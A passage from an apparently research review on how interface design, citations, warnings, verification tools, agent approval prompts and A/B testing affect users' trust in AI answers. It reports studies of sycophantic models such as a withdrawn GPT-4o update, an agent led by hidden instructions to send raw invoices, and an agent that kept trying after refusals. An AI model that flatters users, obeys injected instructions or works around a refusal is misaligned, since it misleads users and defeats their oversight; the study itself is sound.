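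Memory could help here, although none of these studies tried it. An assistant that remembers giving advice about a train refund could ask two weeks later whether the railway paid. It could also record the answers a user has corrected and show them when a similar question comes up. This would give people some of the feedback they otherwise lack. It would work best for questions with clear, early outcomes and hardly at all for relationship advice.

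### Four memory settings

Leaving memory off is the safest default where a wrong answer could do serious harm and personal history rarely changes the right answer. A public service that explains benefit rules could work this way and ask for the few facts it needs each time. The drawback is that users have to repeat themselves, and some will leave out a fact that matters. The setting is too strict if the logs show people retyping the same details, or getting answers that are right for most people but wrong for them.

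Turning memory on with a notice is easy to build and respects people's right to know, but there is little reason to expect it to improve calibration. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment recognised the personalisation and said they felt more influenced, but the personal framing still changed their rankings. A notice at sign-up is even further from the moment when someone decides whether to believe an answer.

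Limiting memory by subject fits the evidence best. The assistant could use remembered facts that change the correct answer, such as a railcard or a country of residence, and leave out opinions and personality when someone asks a factual question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest withholding profiles, or summarising them differently, when the task calls for correction. ChatGPT already offers a version of this, project-only memory, which keeps what a user says in one project out of every other conversation. Limiting memory by subject is harder when the subject changes within a conversation. A chat about a stressful week can turn into a question about sick pay, and the software has to detect the change, so testers should include conversations that switch subject halfway.

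An assistant can also show which memories it used. ChatGPT may list them under an answer as "Sources", where the user can correct or delete some of them, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the response. The list should help people catch outdated facts, but it is less likely to reveal sycophancy, because a memory such as "you work in finance" looks harmless even if it made the model more likely to agree. The model's displayed reasoning may not reveal it either, since Gema and colleagues found that models often leave such influences out.

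A button that answers the question again without memory would be more informative. If the two answers agree, the user's history probably made no difference, and if they conflict, the user knows to check. ChatGPT users can already do this by opening a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized", but someone who has just read an answer they agree with has little reason to bother. For questions about money, health or law, the product could run the comparison itself and tell the user only when the answers differ.

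## Placing sources, warnings and checking steps

Designers usually choose a voice or a portrait for other reasons, with any change in trust a side effect, but they add warnings, sources and checking steps to correct how much users trust AI answers. The effort these measures require ranges from none, for a line of small print, to a decision every few minutes, for someone supervising an AI agent. More demanding measures can do more good, but they also give people more reason to find a way round them.

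### Standing warnings

OpenAI uses the same disclaimer for every ChatGPT answer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In the first of their sunscreen studies, Greussing and colleagues tested a similar warning on 508 people in Germany. Everyone read a chat in which a chatbot explained nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

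Trust in the chatbot was about 0.14 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer, and the credibility of its information was about 0.12 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the data are consistent with drops of up to about 0.3. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was. Asked whether they had received information about the chatbot's data sources, 55% of participants answered wrongly, but the disclaimer had no significant effect on the other participants either.

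All the information in the chat was correct, so a disclaimer that worked would have moved people's ratings further from the truth. This is a general problem with standing warnings. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and users accept 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. A warning that cuts both rates to 75% prevents users from accepting 2.5 wrong answers but makes them reject 47.5 more right ones, or 19 for every wrong answer avoided.

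A warning can work much better if it appears only on doubtful answers. Suppose the software flags 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 70 of the 950 right ones, and users accept 50% of flagged answers instead of 80%. The flag then prevents 9 mistakes but leads users to reject 21 right answers they would have accepted. That is about 2.3 right answers lost for each mistake prevented, down from 19. The software has to be somewhat able to tell which answers are doubtful, but it doesn't need to be very accurate.

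A standing warning takes users almost no time to read, but because it is the same beside every answer, it can at most lower acceptance. It may sometimes do that, since *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple, persistent disclaimer reduced overreliance. A company may also need a warning for legal reasons. To check whether users still notice the warning, a team can change the wording for a random group and ask both groups a few days later what it was about. If both give the same vague answer, users probably aren't reading it.

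### A bundle of safety cues

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a more prominent version with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Participants looked at screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel or services and another about sleep and tiredness. Half the participants saw screenshots that also had source labels and a short panel under each answer. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals.

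The cues raised people's intention to verify the answers from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to rely on the answers hardly changed (4.97 with the cues and 5.03 without), and they rated the chatbot slightly less trustworthy. Mental effort did not increase.

The intention score probably overstates the cues' effect. Its questions covered whether people would check other channels, prefer authoritative sources and consult professionals or experienced people, which is close to the advice just shown in the panel. Behaviour is better evidence, and the result for behaviour was weaker. When the survey offered an optional panel of source information, 42% of people who had seen the cues opened it, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for other ways the groups differed, such as education, the difference could be due to chance.

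Yu and colleagues also report that "trust calibration" improved, but their index is just intended reliance minus intended verification. None of the answers was wrong, so someone who decided to double-check everything would score well despite wasting a lot of time. The study can't show whether the cues would help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The source labels had generic names such as "authoritative source A" and did not correspond to anything the model had consulted. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a product that did the same would give users an unfounded reason to trust its answers.

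### Why an irrelevant citation can raise trust

Users can see at a glance that an answer has a citation, which suggests that evidence supports it. They have to open the source and read it to find out whether it does.

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) cites research by Ding and colleagues (2025), who found that citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant, but that people who checked a mismatched source reported much lower trust. The paper also cites an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support the answer. Newer models may do better, but even a small share of bad citations matters if users don't open them.

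Suppose an assistant tells a passenger that a fare is refundable, and links the claim to a railway page that covers only luggage. Without a link, passengers would accept 70% of wrong answers like this. The link raises that to 80% among those who don't open it and cuts it to 30% among those who do. If a share $c$ of passengers open the link, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is

$$F = 80\%\,(1-c) + 30\%\,c$$

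With citations, overreliance is below 70% only if more than 20% of passengers open the link. If one in 20 opens it, citations raise overreliance to 77.5%, even though they help everyone who uses them.

Real sources can also help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. This is compatible with the finding about irrelevant citations if the people in Kim's experiment looked at the sources, so designers need to know how often users look at them.

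### Four places to put the sources

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four layouts in a study of 372 people in the US. Participants used a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. They had to send the chatbot at least four messages and cite at least four sources.

In the collapsible layout, source details were hidden behind a button. Hover cards appeared when the user pointed at a citation. The footer listed all the sources under each answer, and the sidebar aligned each one with the sentence it supported. The table gives averages per person.

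| Layout | Times they opened a source | Time reading sources | Sources cited in essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Hover card | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Footer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

The chatbot displayed about 26 citations per person, so even the most active group opened a source only about once for every six citations. People with hover cards cited more than four times as many sources as they opened. They could read a snippet on the card, but it may leave out an important qualification.

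These estimates are probably too high for everyday use, because the task required citations and everyone had watched a video on how to use the sources. An ordinary user asking about a train ticket has no such requirement or training.

The layout had no significant effect on trust, perceived transparency or confidence. When He and Liu used a language model to grade the essays for critical thinking, the sidebar raised scores if there were many citations but lowered them if there were few. Their published coefficients imply that the sidebar does better than the collapsible list above roughly 20 citations per session. That threshold is uncertain because the researchers did not assign the number of citations at random, and someone who asks broader questions may get more citations and also write a better essay.

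Policy essays have no right answer, so the experiment did not measure whether users could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It does show that moving the sources is unlikely to fix a product whose users don't read them. For most answers, one link to the exact passage, with the relevant sentence quoted beside it, seems better than eight links to whole pages. A sidebar makes more sense in a research tool.

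People spent about 15 to 20 seconds reading each time they opened a source, so checking takes little time, and only for users who choose to do it. Click counts are a poor measure of attention because hover cards are designed to reduce clicks. A better test is to include a few citations that don't support their claims. If users accept those answers at least as often as properly supported ones, the citations aren't helping them judge which answers to trust.

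### Lower trust with the same edits

PaperTrail does more of the checking for the user. It splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in a set of research papers, and marks the claims that have no support. It also lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer, which is useful because readers rarely notice omissions.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the source passage. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. But people kept about as much of the AI's text with PaperTrail (a score of 0.75, where 1 means no edits) as with ordinary citations (0.73).

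The researchers suggest that participants were too busy learning the interface to act on their doubts. Participants rated PaperTrail's usability lower, at 4.48 compared with 5.05, but did not report a higher workload. They were also unpaid volunteers with about 20 minutes for each text, and rewriting a technical summary is hard.

The measure of reliance may also have missed the most important improvement. It counts how many words people changed, so someone who found and corrected the one false figure in a text would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. Another person could rewrite every sentence for style and keep the false figure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PaperTrail improved discrimination. A better test would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remain after editing.

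The tool makes mistakes too. In tests on two collections of scientific claims, its software recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. If it misses a claim in a paper, it may mark a well-supported statement as unsupported. After a few false alarms like that, users could learn to ignore the marks, and a team would see them open or edit a smaller share of marked claims.

### A button that checks the answer

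A product can also check an answer when the user asks. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested this with 477 people and a health chatbot that gave everyone false information. One version of the chatbot wrote more conversationally than the other. People saw either no checking device, a small warning icon, an optional verification button, or a button they had to click before continuing.

Participants found the conversational version more credible, even for claims as absurd as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who clicked a verification button, who were also less likely to accept the false claims. The icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust, which fits the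 sunscreen result.

Some of the difference between people who clicked the optional button and those who didn't may have existed beforehand, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. The required button avoids this problem. But every answer was false, so anything that lowered belief would look like a success. To show that the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, an experiment would also have to include true answers, and people would have to still believe those after checking.

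The "nearly half" figure also comes from participants who saw one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot they thought they were helping to test. A person on their fortieth answer of the week would probably click less often. Making the check compulsory would get everyone to click, but it wouldn't ensure that they read the result. If each check takes 10 seconds, checking a million answers would take users almost 2,800 hours, most of it spent on answers that were right. If people close the result faster than they could have read it, the required check has stopped working.

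### When web search is one click away

Overreliance might matter less now that people can search the web beside the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

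People still relied heavily on the chatbot. The odds that they answered correctly were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. If everyone had been able to check the answers perfectly, the chatbot's accuracy would have made no difference.

Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Those who already trusted chatbots checked less, even though they most needed the search button. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's own citation links.

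Checking other sources didn't clearly improve accuracy, either. Visiting more ordinary web pages had no detectable effect, while consulting more AI tools was associated with higher accuracy. But the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and took each of the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who searched could easily find the same mistake on a website. Search would probably work better for a question that one official page settles, such as a railway's fare rule.

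Half of the participants had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Yazan and colleagues stress that these participants agreed with wrong answers more than the others did. Their estimates suggest that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with both wrong and right answers, though only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant. Warmth seems to have made people more lenient, which is a reason to test a warm writing style even if names and portraits have little effect.

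A search button therefore does little to correct trust in general. It helps careful people check answers and adds no work for those who don't use it. A product team should look at how use varies between people and answers, because an average of three checks in six could mean that everyone checks half the time, or that half the users check every answer and the rest check none. Neither pattern helps much unless people check incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

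### Making users think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface that makes people think about a question before they can rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways to do this. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, click to ask for the AI's answer, or wait for it.

These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a product team that chose between designs by user satisfaction would probably remove the forcing steps.

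Answering first works because a user who has written down "not refundable" will notice when the assistant disagrees, while a user who sees the assistant's answer first may never form a view. But people also stick to their own answers. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, everyone answered first, yet people who saw no highlighting switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice.

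Later work raises the same doubt. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment in which withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance but did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, and often took more time. Forcing seems to lower acceptance of AI answers more reliably than it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. The 10-second pause in *Adjust for Trust* did make final decisions more accurate, perhaps because it applied only to people with high trust and gave them something to examine.

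Asking users to record their own answer first takes roughly as long as attempting the question. A radiologist has to read the scan anyway, so recording a first opinion adds only a few seconds. For a passenger who has no idea whether a ticket is refundable, the step is pointless, because a guess is not a useful check on the assistant.

Users can complete a forcing step without thinking, for example by typing a single letter as their first answer, picking the same option each time, or clicking to reveal the AI's answer as soon as the page loads. A team can detect this in the logs by checking whether the accuracy of first answers has dropped to the level of guessing.

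### Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent can act as well as answer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. Many agents ask for permission before taking an action that could do damage. In this setting, reliance means approving the action, and overreliance means approving one that the user would have refused if they had understood it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe.

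In a more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts, their approval rate was only about 11 percentage points higher for safe commands than for dangerous ones. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check by default, and the testers were not risking their own files. People who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so the prompts provided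 little protection.

People refuse more often in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants with ordinary permission prompts approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) in which the agent overreached. That rate is still high, but much lower than the testers'.

### Why frequent prompts stop working

Users learn from each safe request that approving is the right response. After 50 of them, someone who approves without reading has been right 50 times and saved several minutes. By the earlier rule, reading no longer seems worthwhile, because the chance of a mistake ($w$) now seems tiny while the effort of reading ($k$) has not changed. Approving without reading may be a sensible response to the prompts people have seen and still be disastrous when a request is unsafe.

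*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that takes a rising approval rate as a sign of satisfied users could therefore be badly mistaken.

Many users eventually turn the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but may not show what the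 script will do.

### What an approval prompt should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

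Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt. Sensitivity ($d'$) in the table comes from the published approval rates.

| What the prompt showed | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | $d'$ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
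| Details, original instructions and a log of past steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the user's original instructions at the top and, above the buttons, a note that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label the request a violation, so people still had to judge whether it was one.

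Better prompts made people stricter, but they also seem to have helped them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. If reviewers with the short description had cut their unsafe approvals to 24% just by being stricter, they would have approved only about 71% of safe requests, whereas people with the best prompt approved 86%. The gain in discrimination ($d'$) from the worst prompt to the best is about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.3, so it is promising but not certain. The difference between the last two versions could easily be due to chance, and with each, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

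Answering 100 requests a day from an agent would take a user about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the best prompt. Few people would put up with that for long. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had little chance to get bored and good reason to stay alert.

### Asking less often

A good prompt is therefore practical only if it is rare. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two common ways to reduce the number of prompts. The user can approve a whole plan once, or the agent can work freely inside a sandbox (an isolated area where it can do little harm) and ask only before an action that would reach outside it.

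Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They pay more attention to plans, although many rejections may just mean that they wanted something done differently. Plan approval would not have prevented the problem in the invoice example, because the hidden instructions changed what the agent did after it started. A product that asks users to approve a plan should ask again when an action departs from it.

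Letting users write their own rules is less promising, since it is hard to foresee everything an agent might do. In an early sample of 94 people from the experiment on permission policies, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered prompts as they arose.

Anthropic uses a classifier, a separate automated check, to decide which actions to block. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people, and Anthropic has since begun making it the default in most Claude apps. A comparison with human reviewers also requires the share of safe commands that each would have blocked under the same conditions. Users may also become even less careful when they know software is checking for them, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

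Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a confidential file. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user could recover from the action, and adding stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if they couldn't. A refusal also has to restrict what the agent does next. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

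A company can test whether users still read approval prompts by copying Anthropic's method of occasionally showing a dangerous request that will never run. The share of these requests that users refuse, grouped by how many prompts they have already seen that day, directly estimates how many prompts the product can show before users approve them by reflex. Approval times are an early sign that is easier to collect. If people approve long commands as quickly as short ones, they have probably stopped reading both.

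## Testing a default on live users

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who knew they were in a study and often saw far more mistakes than a real product makes. To learn how a default affects its own users, a company has to test it on them, usually with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users of a live product to different versions. Companies run these tests constantly but mostly use them to measure ratings, return visits and messages. To measure calibration, they need to track a different outcome and include many more answers.

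### Designing the test

Suppose a railway wants to know whether its assistant should quote the fare rule beside each answer or put it behind a link. Software randomly assigns each user one default and keeps it the same across conversations. Assigning a default to each conversation separately would be a mistake, because someone who saw a quoted rule on Monday might be warier of an answer without one on Tuesday.

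The railway should compare users by the default they started with, even if some later changed it, because people who turn a feature off probably differ from those who keep it. A company choosing a default also needs to know its effect on everyone who starts with it.

For each answer, the railway needs to know whether it was right and whether the user accepted it. It can check refund answers against its fare rules or wait to see whether a claim succeeds, and it can count a filed claim as acceptance. Career advice leaves no such records, so the test should cover only questions with checkable answers and a next step the railway can observe. Graders should not know which version the user had, and the railway should measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

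Even with perfect randomisation, a default can change what people ask. If people ask a spoken assistant easier questions, it will make different kinds of mistakes from the text version, and the two acceptance rates will not be strictly comparable. The railway should therefore also report the number of wrong answers accepted per assigned user, which includes any effect of the default on what people ask.

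### How many answers the test needs

Suppose users now accept 40% of wrong answers, and the railway wants to be able to detect a fall to 35%. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two acceptance rates, the number of wrong answers needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[F_1(1-F_1)+F_2(1-F_2)]}{(F_1-F_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. The result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 wrong answers per version, each from a different user.

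If 5% of answers are wrong, the railway needs about 29,000 answers per version to find that many mistakes. An expert who took two minutes to grade each answer would need almost 2,000 hours for both versions. Software that looks up the fare rules could do most of this grading, but the test would then cover only the kinds of mistake that the software can recognise.

Smaller effects require much more data to detect. To detect a fall from 40% to 37.5%, each version needs about 5,960 wrong answers, or 119,000 answers in total. Many effects of voices and portraits in earlier experiments were no larger than this, so a small company may be unable to measure them on live users.

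Using several answers from each user doesn't solve the problem, because a person who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If each user contributes $m$ wrong answers, the required number of wrong answers grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between users. Biswas and Lin found that about 21% of the variation in whether people questioned an answer lay between conversations. If the same figure applied to users' acceptance of wrong answers, a test with five from each user would need about 2,680 per version instead of 1,470. They could come from only 540 users, but each of those users would have to ask about 100 questions to meet five mistakes.

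### How long to run it

People may study a new source panel for a week because it is new and then ignore it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) separates the lasting effect of a change from the part that grows or shrinks as users get used to it. To look for the changing part, the railway can simply move some of the comparison group onto the new default after, say, six weeks. It can then compare them with people who have had the default all along, using the same week so that both groups face the same train timetable. If the newcomers open the panel far more often, the early results were partly due to novelty.

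Many commercial tests are too short to show long-term effects. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests of new models for Meta's AI characters. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports that companies generally find it infeasible to run experiments long enough to observe long-term outcomes directly.

Users won't necessarily become better calibrated during a longer test. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback didn't learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. If the railway's passengers never find out which answers were mistaken, they may learn little more in six months than in six weeks.

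### Results for different groups

A default can improve the average result while seriously harming some users. If acceptance of wrong answers falls from 40% to 35% overall, it may have fallen to 30% among four-fifths of users and risen to 55% among the rest. The railway should therefore check the results separately for groups that might react differently, such as new users, people who use screen readers and speakers of each language.

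Detecting a five-point fall within one group takes 1,470 wrong answers per version from that group. Showing that the effect differs by five points between two equally large groups takes about four times the original sample, or 117,000 answers per version. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent groups and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The railway should name the few groups it cares about before the test starts and treat findings in any other group as ideas for a later test.

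### Fixing the decision rule

Before the test starts, the railway should write down what result would make it adopt the new default. A rule based only on how often users accept wrong answers would favor a default that made them reject every answer.

When 5% of answers are wrong and acceptance of wrong answers falls from 40% to 35%, users accept 2.5 fewer of them per 1,000 answers. But each one-point fall in acceptance of right answers means they also reject 9.5 more right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the new default is worthwhile only if acceptance of right answers falls by less than about 2.6 points. The test can measure a fall of that size because it would include about 28,000 right answers per version. If users accept 80% of those, the margin of error for the change is about 0.7 points.

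If the two errors did equal harm, the largest tolerable fall would be only 0.26 points, which is too small for this test to detect. The team needs to agree on the relative harm before the test starts, because it determines how large the test has to be. The test also needs a fixed end date, because someone who checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will get a false alarm much more than 5% of the time.

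### Planting errors

The railway could run a far smaller test by deliberately putting mistakes into the product. It would give one false answer to each of 1,470 users per version and skip the other 56,000 answers. But at acceptance rates of 40% and 35%, about 1,100 people would believe something false that the railway had written. Some would miss a refund, and if the product gave medical advice, some could be hurt.

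People in laboratory experiments at least know they are taking part in one. Jones and colleagues had ethics board approval, told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and promised a full explanation at the end. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes another approved experiment, in which researchers put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers for three tasks, recorded what participants did, and measured how much of the misinformation ended up in their finished work. Users who have only accepted a product's general terms of service have not given comparable consent to being misled.

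Using mistakes the product makes on its own avoids this problem, since people would have received them anyway. But once a grader knows that a passenger got a wrong answer, the railway should tell the passenger, ideally before they lose money. The correction may make that person more careful, so researchers should exclude their later answers from the analysis or study them separately.

The railway could also invite users to join a test panel. Members would agree to see some false answers while working on made-up journeys, and would be told which answers were false at the end of each session. This is probably the best way to study rare or dangerous mistakes, though volunteers may check answers more carefully than other users. A live test, using only mistakes the AI makes on its own, can then show whether the panel's results hold in ordinary use.

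Testing on simulated users costs less, and a language model can play thousands of passengers without misleading any real ones. But *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) shows that such a test gives correct results only if the model's responses are a valid substitute for people's, and nobody can verify this for a truly new design. Simulations can help a team find confusing screens before a live test, but they can't show how many people will believe a wrong answer.

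### Metrics that can reward overtrust

Companies can test a default using the ratings, return visits and message counts they already have for every user, but ratings miss the mistakes that users don't notice. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and users give a thumbs-down to every mistake they spot. If a warmer voice cuts the share they spot from 40% to 20%, thumbs-downs for mistakes fall from 2% of answers to 1%, and the product looks better because users are missing more of its mistakes.

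People miss mistakes when they rate answers. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of an AI's feedback on their work 4.3 out of 5 when it was correct and 4.0 when it was wrong. The feedback was wrong in only nine of the compared cases, so the ratings may contain some information about correctness, but clearly not much. Votes can also depend on things other than the text, such as streaming, as the compar:IA experiment by Chen and colleagues showed.

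Ratings can favour agreement too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, even though such answers could harm their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and a separate set that users had rated. In the rated set, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-ups than average. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the researchers mostly measured potential harm rather than actual harm.

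Return visits have a similar weakness. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A retention test would favour that AI even if users learned nothing true from it.

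Message counts are harder to interpret because they can rise for opposite reasons. Someone may write again because they trust the assistant, or because they think it made a mistake. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective AI lower on respect than a highly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47), but exchanged about as many messages with each (an average of 3.57 and 3.28, respectively).

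### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but the company began withdrawing it the following Monday because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

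This changed the model's behaviour, so it is not evidence about interface features such as voices or portraits. It is relevant because an interface test would be judged by the same kinds of metrics.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The update generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impressions.

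Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the test were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees. The random assignment seems to have worked. The test correctly found a version that people liked and used more, but OpenAI had not measured whether that version's answers were true.

A test with graded answers might have caught part of the problem, particularly if it included questions from people with mistaken beliefs. It would have missed much of the rest, because questions such as whether to confront a sister have no answer key. That is a good reason to keep human testers as well. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as hallucination or personality even when A/B results look good.

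Restoring the previous version didn't solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, including the one the company had restored. If a company compares each new version only with the last one, small changes can add up to a large one, so it should also keep a fixed reference version for its calibration tests.

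OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argued that a single default could not suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users. Offering more personalities helps, but people may well choose the one that agrees with them. Some users remained attached to GPT-4o for months. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026.

### Published experiments on real customers

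Researchers have tested human-like cues on paying customers, but mostly to see whether the cues increase sales. *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) describes an experiment with a US retailer that bought back used maternity clothes through a chatbot. Each of 323 customers got a random combination of three features: a joke, a delay that imitated typing, and a "social presence" package with a human first name, casual language and typing indicators. The chatbot then offered a randomly varied price.

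About 2.6% of customers completed the sale with none of the features. The rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with one feature, 5.0 with two and 10.8 with all three, though the result for two could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 546 customers, the social presence package alone raised the rate by about 5 points (p = 0.046). Schanke and colleagues published the work in *Information Systems Research* in 2021.

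Customers also became more sensitive to the price when the chatbot had all three features. An extra dollar per item raised the chance of a sale by about 21 percentage points more than it did with none of them. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people judge an offer's fairness more closely when it seems to come from a person. If so, human-like cues could sometimes make people more discerning. But only about 27 customers in the experiment completed a sale, and probably five or six of them had seen all three features, so this finding is very tentative. The experiment also shows only that the cues affected sales. It didn't test whether customers believed the right things, because an offer of $3.50 for a dress can't be true or false.

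Other field experiments also measured outcomes that don't show whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, studied how telling customers they were dealing with a chatbot affected purchases, in an experiment with more than 6,200 people. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on customers who had just seen a chatbot misunderstand them. When a human agent then replied very quickly with AI help, customers took the speed to mean they were still talking to the chatbot, and their mood worsened.

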